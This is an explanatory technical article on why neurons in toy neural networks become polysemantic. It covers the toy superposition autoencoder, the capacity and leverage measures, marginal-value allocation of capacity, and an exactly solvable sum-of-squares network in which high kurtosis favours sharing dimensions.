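# How capacity, the output nonlinearity and the loss function determine polysemanticity in toy neural networks

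## The toy autoencoder and the choices built into it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often start by looking for what makes each neuron respond. Some neurons respond to only one feature of the input and are called monosemantic, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated features and is called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

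Clean neurons seem to be rare in language models. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 in short descriptions written by a larger model, GPT-4. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. (That count lumps polysemantic neurons together with neurons that nobody can describe at all, so it is a loose guide to how common polysemanticity is.)

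The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so it has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more than m features by giving them directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, which is a false signal in the output for one feature whenever an overlapping feature is active.

This is hard to test on a real network because there is no agreed list of its features. In small networks trained on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, and each one is an independent input variable. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that a neuron combining several of these variables is unambiguously polysemantic. Most of this work derives from one model, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built at the AI company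 Anthropic and described in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 with a small probability p, called the activation probability, and is zero otherwise. A small p means sparse features. The original paper uses S = 1 − p instead. Elhage and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have worked as well.

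The network compresses these n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the input from h. There are two versions:

h = Wx, x′ = Wᵀh + b (linear readout)

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) (output ReLU)

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is the embedding vector of feature i, which gives the feature's direction and length in the hidden space. The list b holds one constant, called a bias, for each output. A network trained to reproduce its input is an autoencoder, and the short list in the middle is its bottleneck.

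Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small, averaged over many random inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. It sets how much an error in that feature adds to the loss and has no effect on the data.

Interference appears as soon as one multiplies out the readout. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write output i, before any ReLU, as

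‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal. The sum after it is the interference, which is zero for every input only if W_i is perpendicular to all the other embedding vectors.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three colours in two dimensions. It places red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the three vectors have length 1 and each pair has dot product −1/2. With no bias, pure red of strength 1 gives a linear readout of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of green and blue. The two values of −1/2 are interference. Some inputs also become identical in the hidden layer. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to the hidden point (1/3, 0), so no readout can distinguish them. But if at most two colours are present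 at once, every hidden point has only one possible source. Sparsity makes it workable to pack three features into two dimensions because some inputs then don't occur, or occur so seldom that errors on them add little to the average loss.

### What happened when they trained it

In their basic experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and gave feature i an importance of 0.7^i. Each feature is 70 per cent as important as the one before it, and the last is about a thousandth as important as the first. The top five account for about 83 per cent of the total importance.

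The length of W_i, the embedding vector of feature i, is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. To measure whether a represented feature shares its direction with others, W_i is rescaled to length 1 and its squared dot products with all the other embedding vectors are added up. A sum of zero means that the feature shares its direction with no other feature.

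The linear version kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, regardless of how sparse the data was. In such a network, WᵀW is an identity matrix on the five kept features and zero elsewhere, and the bias for each dropped feature equals that feature's average value, p/2. The network therefore always outputs the average for a dropped feature, which adds a loss equal to the feature's importance times its variance. For this data, the variance is p/3 − p²/4.

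With an output ReLU and dense features (p = 1), the result was the same. As p fell, the ReLU version began to represent extra features with overlapping embedding vectors. The overlap started among the less important features, while the most important kept their own dimensions, and it spread until every feature overlapped with others on the sparsest data. Scherlis and colleagues call the share of a dimension given to a feature its capacity, which is 0 for an ignored feature, 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, and in between for a shared one.

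A larger run with 80 features, 20 hidden dimensions and importance 0.9^i gave essentially the same result at a larger scale. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results, in comments published with the paper. The versions with and without the ReLU used the same feature importances I_i, data and loss, so there is little doubt that the ReLU causes the difference between them within this setup.

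### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without the features being in superposition. Suppose two features are embedded in two dimensions as the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each of the two neurons responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the vectors are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a linear readout recovers both exactly. This is just a code with one feature per neuron, rotated by 45 degrees relative to the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a code can involve every neuron in representing every input and still hold no more features than it has dimensions.

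Polysemanticity can also arise without rotation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that multiplies two numbers x and y, where the natural solution has neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Anyone who varied x and y one at a time would call those neurons mixed, although the problem has only two dimensions. Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report work by Lecomte and co-authors on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation (an added penalty during training) kept them there.

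Shi and colleagues therefore follow Prieto and colleagues in defining superposition by the embedding vectors, not the neurons. Features are in superposition if each feature's vector overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover all the features to a stated accuracy. This is stricter than the 2022 paper's test, which is that WᵀW has no inverse. Taken literally, even the linear network with its fifteen ignored features would pass that test, because WᵀW never has an inverse when n is larger than m. The test is therefore of little use for the toy model unless the ignored features are removed first.

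The reverse inference is safer. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one of them. But this applies only if the layer has neurons in a meaningful sense, and the hidden layer of the toy autoencoder arguably has none. That layer is linear. Since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation matrix O, replacing W with OW leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged, so the axes of the hidden space are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something, typically an activation function, singles out the axes. The basic experiment demonstrates overlap between embedding vectors, and any statement about polysemantic neurons is an inference from that overlap.

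The paper checks the inference in two further models. One puts a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as on the output. Its results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting shown, with 10 features, 5 neurons and importance 0.75^i. At p of about 0.5 and above, every neuron was monosemantic. At p between 0.05 and 0.08, all five were polysemantic and together represented eight features. The paper admits a weakness in this model: the hidden ReLU does nothing useful when the task is to copy the input. If the hidden layer has a bias, training pushes the neurons into the range where the ReLU has no effect.

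The other model needs its hidden ReLU because it must output the absolute value of each feature, and features range from −1 to 1. It has 40 neurons for 100 features. The neurons stayed monosemantic down to p = 0.3, a few slightly mixed ones appeared at 0.1, and all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.001. This is decent support for interpreting overlap as polysemanticity. But this model also differs in its task, its data and its separate input and output weights, so the experiment can't show which of these differences the result depends on.

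### Five choices at once

The original autoencoder has the same difficulty. There were reasons for its design, but it combined at least five choices, and later work has varied each of them.

1. **The task is reconstruction.** The network stores features and gives them back. Scherlis and colleagues instead study a network that has to compute something, a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, with fewer neurons than features.

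2. **The weights are tied.** The readout uses Wᵀ, the same matrix turned on its side. Elhage and colleagues wanted no ambiguity about which hidden direction belongs to which feature, and they found that it worked. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, use one matrix to compress and another to decompress. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the product of those two matrices ends up looking much like WᵀW in the tied model, with equal entries on the diagonal and small ones averaging zero elsewhere. For large networks with an output ReLU, then, tying may not matter much.

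3. **The output passes through a ReLU.** The argument for it is that a real network applies an activation function when it puts its features to use. That is a reason to have some nonlinearity, and it doesn't single out this one.

4. **The loss is squared error, summed over all outputs.** A false signal on an inactive feature therefore counts in the same way as a wrong value on an active one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this the mainstream approach and replace it with a different requirement, that the output be non-zero for exactly the active features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* objects that the toy model penalises any positive interference, where real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts. As stated this goes too far, since a negative bias followed by a ReLU does remove small positive interference. But the same bias also shrinks the true signal, so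 the removal isn't free, and the objection keeps some of its force.

5. **The features are independent and never negative.** Independence makes interference behave like noise. Prieto and colleagues drop it, training autoencoders on which words occur together in passages of text, and find that interference can then help: an active "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Non-negativity matters for another reason. If no target is ever below zero, clipping a negative output to zero can only bring it closer to the target.

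Researchers still use this setup with all five choices in place. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) train a tied autoencoder with an output ReLU and squared error on 10,000 independent, non-negative features. The features are equally important, and about 50 are active at a time. In narrow networks, they split into a represented group and an ignored group even though all of them are statistically alike. Every feature gets a sizeable embedding vector only above a certain width.

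Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they thought there was a good chance that the geometric patterns in their embedding vectors were at least partly peculiar to the toy model. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who had replicated the experiments, reported that the diagrams showing when a feature is ignored, shared or dedicated look quite different under different activation functions. If changing one of the five choices can change the diagrams this much, then "sparse features lead to superposition" is at best an incomplete statement, because it doesn't specify which choices the result depends on.

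## Capacity as a limited budget shared among features

When a network has fewer dimensions than features, representing one feature more cleanly often means representing another less cleanly. Scherlis and colleagues measure how much of the hidden space each feature takes up, then use the standard mathematics of allocating a fixed budget to work out when features should share dimensions.

### Measuring a feature's share

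The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, including i itself. The numerator is therefore one of its terms, so C_i can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if W_i is perpendicular to all the other embedding vectors. For a zero vector the formula is undefined, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0. Elhage and colleagues had already used the same quantity in a different algebraic form, under the name "feature dimensionality". (The word "capacity" has other uses too. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by it, including the number of distinct messages a layer can carry at a given precision.)

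Three small arrangements of vectors of length 1 show how the formula works:

- **Antipodal pair.** Two features sit at +1 and −1 on a single dimension. Their dot product is −1, so each has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- **Triangle.** Three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each dot product is −1/2, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- **Pentagon.** Five features lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Each has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, with squared dot products of about 0.095 and 0.655. These four add up to 1.5, so the capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5.

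The totals are 1, 2 and 2, the number of dimensions used in each case. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed m, but it can be smaller. One example is the set of vectors e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1) and (e1 + e2)/√2. The first two each have capacity 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and the third has capacity 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. The total is 11/6, slightly less than the two dimensions available.

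Capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout, if the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Without a bias, the linear readout of feature i is Σ_j (W_i · W_j) x_j. Its covariance with x_i is W_i · W_i, and its variance is Σ_j (W_i · W_j)². Squaring the covariance and dividing by the two variances gives C_i. A capacity of 2/3 therefore means that the linear readout, suitably rescaled, accounts for two thirds of the feature's variance.

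The activation probability p doesn't appear in the capacity formula. For an antipodal pair, the linear readout of the first feature is x_1 − x_2, and its squared correlation with x_1 is 1/2 however sparse the data is. A nonlinear readout can recover more. Shi and colleagues show that when each feature is either 0 or 1 and the output passes through a ReLU, the share of variance recovered is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.89 at p = 0.1. The formula also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Two features with the same embedding vector also have capacity 1/2 each, but no readout could tell them apart. Capacity describes how the vectors are arranged, but how well a network can recover the features also depends on the decoder.

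### Spending the budget

The capacities don't determine W, because rotating all the feature vectors together or scaling them up by the same factor leaves every C_i unchanged. Scherlis and colleagues therefore write the loss as L(C_1, …, C_n, S), where S is the remaining information needed to determine W. They first hold the capacities fixed and choose the S that minimizes the loss, so the resulting loss depends only on the capacities.

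Next they assume that this loss never rises when a feature gets more capacity. The best solution can then use the whole budget, and the capacities add up to m. To minimise the loss under that constraint they use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that works like a price per unit of capacity, and minimise

L(C_1, …, C_n) + λ(Σ_i C_i − m)

with each C_i between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative with respect to C_i to zero gives

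−∂L/∂C_i = λ

The left side is the marginal value of capacity for feature i, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as that feature gets more of it. A feature whose capacity is already 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so for it the equation becomes an inequality. At the minimum:

- a shared feature (0 < C_i < 1) has a marginal value equal to λ;
- a dedicated feature (C_i = 1) has a marginal value of λ or more;
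- an ignored feature (C_i = 0) has a marginal value of λ or less.

If two shared features had marginal values of 5 and 3, moving a small amount ε of capacity from the second to the first would lower the loss by about 2ε, so the allocation couldn't have been the best one. Such a move is impossible only if the first feature already has a full dimension or the second already has none.

A made-up example produces all three outcomes. Each feature's marginal value falls in a straight line as its own capacity grows.

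| Feature | Marginal value | Capacity when m = 2 | Capacity when m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4C_1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 − 4C_2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 − 4C_3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 − 2C_4 | 0 | 1/3 |

With two dimensions, λ is 3. Feature 1 still has a marginal value of 6 at full capacity, so it gets a dimension to itself. Feature 4 has a marginal value of only 2 even at zero capacity, so it gets none. Features 2 and 3 split the remaining dimension so that each has a marginal value of 3. Adding a third dimension lowers λ to 4/3. Feature 2 then gets its own dimension, and features 3 and 4 share the remaining one, even though the formulas for marginal value haven't changed.

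Elhage and colleagues had noticed that many features in their trained networks had a capacity of 0 or 1, with sharp boundaries between the two. The rule explains this, because a feature gets a capacity of exactly 1 if its whole marginal-value curve lies above λ, and exactly 0 if the whole curve lies below λ.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Whether features share a dimension depends on which way their marginal-value curves slope. If two identical features compete for one dimension, each reduces the loss by the area under its marginal-value curve, up to the capacity it receives.

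Suppose the marginal value is 3 − 2C, so returns diminish. Giving the whole dimension to one feature lowers the loss by 2. Giving two features half each lowers it by 1.25 per feature, or 2.5 in total, so sharing is better. If the marginal value is instead 1 + 2C, returns increase. Giving one feature the whole dimension again lowers the loss by 2, but splitting it lowers the loss by only 0.75 per feature, or 1.5 in total, so sharing is worse. If the marginal value is 2 throughout, every split is equally good.

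The even split satisfies the equal-marginal-value condition in all three cases, but with increasing returns it is the worst way to divide the dimension. The condition is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient.

The same reasoning extends to any number of features. With increasing returns, whenever two features have fractional capacities, moving capacity from one of them to the other lowers the loss. So at most one feature can keep a fractional capacity. Since the budget m is a whole number and all the other capacities are 0 or 1, that feature's capacity must also be 0 or 1, and there is no superposition.

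This argument works only if each feature's curve does not depend on how much capacity the other features get. If giving one feature more capacity raised the value of capacity for another by enough, sharing could persist even with increasing returns. The condition holds exactly in the network that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, which computes a weighted sum of squares, but there is no general reason for it to hold in other networks.

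In that network, sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing returns. Sachan, a co-author of the paper, later suggested in a forum discussion that there is probably a fundamental connection between sparsity and diminishing returns, because sparser features led to more polysemanticity in every model the group examined, and polysemanticity should occur only where returns diminish. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for diminishing returns here is the same capacity allocations that diminishing returns are meant to explain.

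At least one result seems to require that a feature's marginal value rise at first and then fall as its capacity grows, so that a very small share of a dimension lowers the loss very little. Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks split identical features into represented and ignored groups. The represented features always outnumbered the dimensions, so they must have been sharing them. If marginal value fell all the way from C = 0, an ignored feature would have a higher marginal value than the represented ones, and shifting some capacity to it would lower the loss. This is an interpretation, because Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing the losses of represented and ignored features and don't compute marginal-value curves.

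### The two assumptions

The derivation does not use the formula for C_i. Scherlis and colleagues point out that any measure of capacity would lead to the same rule if more capacity never increases the loss and each allocation within the limits can be produced by some embedding matrix.

They prove the second condition for their own measure. For any capacities C_i between 0 and 1 that add up to m, there is a matrix W with perpendicular rows of length 1, whose column i has squared length C_i. In such a matrix, each feature's capacity is the squared length of its embedding vector. The key step splits one feature's capacity C between two features by rotating its column together with a column of zeros by an angle θ. The two features then have capacities C cos²θ and C sin²θ, and varying θ gives any division of C. For features 2 and 3 in the table, with m = 2, placing vectors of length √3/2 and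 1/2 on the same line gives capacities of 3/4 and 1/4.

This construction, however, ties each vector's length to its capacity. Scherlis and colleagues remark that this does no harm in their own network but may be too restrictive for the autoencoder, whose loss may be lower at other lengths. An allocation can therefore be possible even if the lengths that come with it reconstruct the features badly.

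The first condition is harder to justify in general. Scherlis and colleagues derive it for their own network and otherwise appeal to intuition. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the autoencoder in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 tied autoencoders with an output ReLU and squared error, each with 1,024 equally important features. The width ranged from 16 to 512, and the share of zeros in the data ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. Total capacity was close to m throughout, falling slightly short on the sparsest data. We would expect this if capacity is always worth having, but it doesn't test whether the shared features had equal marginal values.

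Correlated features may well violate the condition. In the word-occurrence autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, moving the helpful "December" vector away from "Christmas" would tend to raise both features' capacities but could also increase the loss.

### Leverage, a second measure

Capacity is tied to one particular readout, the matrix Wᵀ. Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative in an appendix, which other authors call leverage:

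h_i = W_iᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ W_i

The matrix W Wᵀ describes how the embedding vectors are spread across the hidden space, and it has an inverse if they span all m dimensions. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for uneven spread. The calculation amounts to stretching and squeezing the hidden space until the vectors cover every direction evenly, and then measuring the squared length of feature i's new vector.

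The leverages always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ W Wᵀ, an identity matrix of size m. Ivanov and colleagues use this for a short proof of the capacity limit. The denominator of C_i equals W_iᵀ (W Wᵀ) W_i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ [W_iᵀ (W Wᵀ) W_i] × [W_iᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ W_i]

Dividing by the first bracket gives C_i ≤ h_i for every feature. The total capacity is therefore at most m, and it reaches m only if C_i = h_i for every feature.

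Leverages and capacities differ for the vectors e1, e2 and (e1 + e2)/√2. Here W Wᵀ has 3/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it, and its inverse has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. The leverages are therefore 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 2. The capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to only 11/6, so part of the budget of 2 is unused.

The extra share for e1 comes from a better readout. Reading out along e1 gives x_1 + x_3/√2, where the interference comes only from the third feature and has variance 1/2. Reading out along (1, −1/3) adds some interference from the second feature but reduces that from the third, so the total variance falls to 1/3. The squared correlation with x_1 rises from 2/3 to 3/4, which is the leverage of e1.

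Scherlis and colleagues suspected that a feature's leverage, h_i, was the squared correlation for the best linear readout, but said they hadn't checked the mathematics. A theorem in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) confirms this for uncorrelated features of variance 1. If a linear readout has a response of 1 to feature i, its squared responses to all the other features sum to at least 1/h_i − 1, and one readout attains this minimum. The output of that readout has a variance of 1/h_i, of which 1 comes from feature i, so its squared correlation with the feature is h_i.

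One drawback of leverage is that it can jump when W barely changes. For example, if two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, ε), where ε is tiny but not zero, both leverages are exactly 1, because a readout can in principle separate the features by magnifying the tiny difference. At ε = 0, both drop to 1/2. The capacities stay close to 1/2 throughout, which seems a fairer description of two nearly identical vectors. We can also use total capacity, but not total leverage, to judge whether a network arranges its features efficiently, because total leverage is m for any W whose feature vectors span all m dimensions.

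Both measures depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Borobia and colleagues therefore rescale every column to length 1 before comparing the leverages of different networks. Scherlis and colleagues left open which measure would be more useful in realistic models.

### What sets the budget and what sets the curves

The width of the hidden layer, m, alone sets the budget. Changing the features' importance or sparsity, the output function, or the loss doesn't change m, and can affect the allocation only by changing the marginal-value curves.

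The loss has this effect even when the capacities stay the same. For example, six features in three dimensions can form three antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes, or they can lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, where every pair has a dot product of plus or minus 1/√5. Each feature has capacity 1/2 in both arrangements, because its squared overlaps with the others add up to 1. The fourth powers of those overlaps add up to 1 for the antipodal pairs but only 1/5 for the icosahedron. A loss that depends on squared overlaps is therefore the same for both arrangements, while one that depends on fourth powers strongly favours the icosahedron. With an output ReLU, the signs of the overlaps matter as well. The best S for a given set of capacities therefore depends on the loss and the output function, and so does the value of extra capacity.

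One can still compute C_i in other kinds of network, given a list of features and a vector for each. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) does so for networks trained on a Boolean task, counting each clause of the logical formula as a feature, and treats high capacity as a sign of low polysemanticity. But high capacity doesn't guarantee this, because two perpendicular features each have capacity 1 even in a rotated code whose neurons are all polysemantic. Measuring capacities this way also doesn't provide the marginal-value curves needed to predict which features will share.

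Scherlis and colleagues say that the shapes of their curves are specific to their toy model. When a reader asked whether changing the curves could make a trained network monosemantic, Sachan agreed that increasing returns would have that effect. But Sachan said the group had no general technique for defining capacity across architectures and loss functions, and so no obvious way to add a loss term that would produce increasing returns.

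## A network where the allocation can be solved exactly

Applying the equal-marginal-value rule requires each feature's marginal-value curve, which nobody can write down for most networks. Scherlis and colleagues chose a network for which they could. Its neurons square their inputs, and its task is to compute a single number from the features instead of copying them.

### A sum of squares

The network has to learn the function

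y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

The positive number v_i is the importance of feature i. It is a coefficient in the target here, whereas importance in the autoencoder is a weight on the loss. Leaving out feature i increases the loss by an amount proportional to v_i².

Each of the m neurons takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it. The output adds up these squares and a bias:

ŷ = ‖Wx‖² + b

With n neurons, the network could give each feature its own neuron with weight √v_i and make no error at all. With fewer, it must either drop some features or mix them. If one neuron receives two features with weights a and c, it computes

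(a x_1 + c x_2)² = a² x_1² + c² x_2² + 2ac x_1 x_2

The first two terms belong in the target. The third does not, and it is the form that interference takes in this network.

Training minimises the squared error (ŷ − y)². Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, so their values fall on both sides of zero, unlike those in the original autoencoder.

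### The expected loss

Let n_i be the squared length ‖W_i‖² of feature i's embedding vector (n without a subscript is still the number of features). Multiplying out ‖Wx‖² gives the error

ŷ − y = Σ_i (n_i − v_i) x_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (W_i · W_j) x_i x_j + b

Every x_i² averages 1 and every product x_i x_j averages 0, so the best bias is −Σ_i (n_i − v_i). The error then has mean zero, and the expected loss equals its variance. The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances simply add up. The variance of x_i² is E[x_i⁴] − 1, or k − 1, because the fourth moment of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 is its kurtosis k. The variance of x_i x_j is E[x_i²] E[x_j²] = 1, whatever the kurtosis. The result is

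E[L] = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

where the second sum counts each pair twice.

The first term concerns real correlations in the data. The target has covariance (k − 1)v_i with x_i², and the network's output has covariance (k − 1)n_i, so this term is zero if every squared length matches its importance. The second term concerns false correlations, which Scherlis and colleagues call "hallucinated". The target is uncorrelated with x_i x_j, but the output's covariance with x_i x_j is 2 W_i · W_j. A network with too few neurons can't make both terms zero, and its output may include some false correlations because this lets it capture more of the true ones.

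### Why high kurtosis favours sharing

The kurtosis appears only in the first term, so raising it makes missing a true correlation more costly relative to adding a false one. Two features of importance 1 competing for one neuron show where the balance tips. If the neuron serves only the first feature, the loss is k − 1, all of it from the second. If both features get squared length t, the loss is

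2(k − 1)(t − 1)² + 4t²

The best t is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is lower than the loss without sharing, k − 1, exactly when k is above 3. At k = 9, for example, sharing lowers the loss from 8 to 3.2.

Sparsity matters because it raises the kurtosis. If a feature is non-zero with probability p, and its non-zero values have mean 0, its kurtosis is 1/p times the kurtosis of those values. Values distributed uniformly over a range symmetric about zero have a kurtosis of 9/5, so the feature has k = 9/(5p). Its kurtosis is therefore 1.8 if it is always active, 3 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.2.

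This is because a rarer feature must take larger values to keep its variance at 1. Its typical squared value when active grows like 1/p, so x_i² is occasionally large and has a high variance. The product x_i x_j also takes larger values, but both features are active together only with probability p², and the two effects on its variance cancel exactly.

The level of sparsity at which sharing begins therefore depends on the distribution of the non-zero values. If they are uniform, sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. If they are always +c or −c, their kurtosis is 1 and sharing begins only below p = 1/3. If they are Gaussian, with kurtosis 3, any sparsity is enough. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the fourth moment explains one role of sparsity but does not make sparsity a general criterion for sharing.

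The dividing value of 3 is the kurtosis of a Gaussian variable. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) uses the standard names super-Gaussian for distributions with higher kurtosis and sub-Gaussian for those with lower kurtosis. It also notes that a variable with a kurtosis of 3 need not be Gaussian. For example, the uniform feature with p = 0.6 has a kurtosis of 3 but is exactly zero 40 per cent of the time.

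### The marginal value of capacity

The capacity formula makes it possible to remove the overlaps from the loss. By the definition of C_i, the squared overlaps of feature i with the other features add up to n_i²/C_i − n_i². The expected loss becomes

E[L] = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² + 2n_i²(1/C_i − 1) ]

Each bracket contains the length and capacity of only one feature. Interference affects the bracket only through that feature's capacity, regardless of which other features cause it, so the feature's marginal-value curve doesn't shift when other features gain or lose capacity.

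For a given capacity, setting the derivative with respect to n_i to zero gives the best squared length:

n_i = (k − 1) v_i C_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

At C_i = 1 this equals v_i. A shared feature has a smaller squared length than it would based on its importance alone, because shortening its vector also reduces its false correlations.

The remaining step is to differentiate the loss with respect to C_i. A small change in capacity also changes the best n_i, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because n_i is already at its best value. Only the direct effect remains, so the marginal value is

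−∂L/∂C_i = 2n_i²/C_i² = 2 [ (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2) ]²

The sign of k − 3 determines whether the denominator grows or shrinks as C_i increases. For uniform features of importance 1, the marginal values are:

| Activation probability p | Kurtosis k | At C = 0 | At C = 1/2 | At C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 32 | 5.12 | 2 |

Returns to capacity increase for dense features and diminish for sparse ones, with the changeover at kurtosis k = 3. The marginal value of capacity is (k − 1)²v_i²/2 when a feature has none, and it reaches 2v_i² as the feature approaches a full dimension, whatever its kurtosis. The starting value is 100 times as large at p = 0.2 as at p = 1.

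Part of this contrast comes from fixing the variance at 1. If the features kept the range −1 to 1 as they became sparser, the loss would be multiplied by p²/9. Going from p = 1 to p = 0.2 would then raise the value of the first bit of a dimension from 0.036 to 0.14 and lower the value of the last bit from 0.22 to 0.009. The allocation is the same on either scale, because rescaling multiplies every feature's curve by the same number.

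### The allocation in closed form

When k is above 3, all shared features must have the same marginal value, 2n_i²/C_i². They must therefore have the same ratio n_i/C_i. Call this ratio ρ. The price λ in the general rule is then 2ρ², and solving for the capacity gives

C_i = [ (k − 1)v_i/ρ − 2 ] / (k − 3)

If this is negative, the capacity is 0, and if it is above 1, the capacity is 1. The capacities must add up to m, which determines ρ.

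The network does not represent features with importance v_i below 2ρ/(k − 1), gives each feature with v_i above ρ its own dimension, and has the features in between share dimensions. The top of this middle range is (k − 1)/2 times the bottom, so at k = 9 features can share only if their importances are within a factor of 4 of one another. At p = 0.01 the factor is almost 90, and at k = 3 the top and bottom of the range are equal.

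When k is below 3, returns increase and nothing is shared. The m most important features get a dimension each.

Both assumptions behind the general rule hold here. The marginal value is a square, so extra capacity never raises the loss. The required embedding matrix also exists. Scherlis and colleagues' general construction makes squared lengths proportional to capacities, as the best solution requires for the shared features (n_i = ρC_i). A dedicated feature is perpendicular to all the others, so its length can be set freely.

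### Six features in three dimensions

Take six uniform features active 20 per cent of the time, so that k = 9, and three neurons. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If all six share, the formula for capacity becomes (4v_i/ρ − 1)/3. Adding up the six capacities and setting the total to 3 gives ρ = 4(5 + V)/15. The capacity of the feature with importance V is then

C = (1/3) [ 15V/(5 + V) − 1 ]

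This reaches 0 at V = 5/14, or about 0.36, and 1 at V = 20/11, or about 1.82.

| V | Capacity of this feature | Capacity of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

Below 0.36 the other five features divide three dimensions among themselves, and above 1.82 they divide two.

At V = 1 every feature has capacity 1/2 and squared length 0.8. The total loss is 9.6, of which 7.68 comes from false correlations. An all-or-nothing allocation, which gives three features a dimension each and ignores the rest, would produce no false correlations but have a loss of 24. With dense features (k = 1.8) the all-or-nothing allocation is better, with a loss of 2.4 compared with about 3.4 for the even split. At k = 3 both have a loss of 6.

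The same limits can be derived for any n, m and k above 3 by comparing marginal values. Suppose the network ignores the feature with importance V. The other n − 1 features are alike, so each gets capacity m/(n − 1). The network begins to represent the ignored feature when its marginal value at C = 0 equals theirs. Taking square roots and cancelling common factors gives

V/2 = 1 / [ (k − 3)m/(n − 1) + 2 ]

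and therefore

V = 2(n − 1) / [ (k − 3)m + 2(n − 1) ]

For the upper limit, the feature has a dimension to itself and the others have (m − 1)/(n − 1) each. Its marginal value at C = 1 equals theirs when

V = (k − 1)(n − 1) / [ (k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1) ]

Both expressions equal 1 at k = 3. With six features and three dimensions, they give:

| Activation probability p | Kurtosis k | Ignored below V = | Dedicated above V = |
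|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
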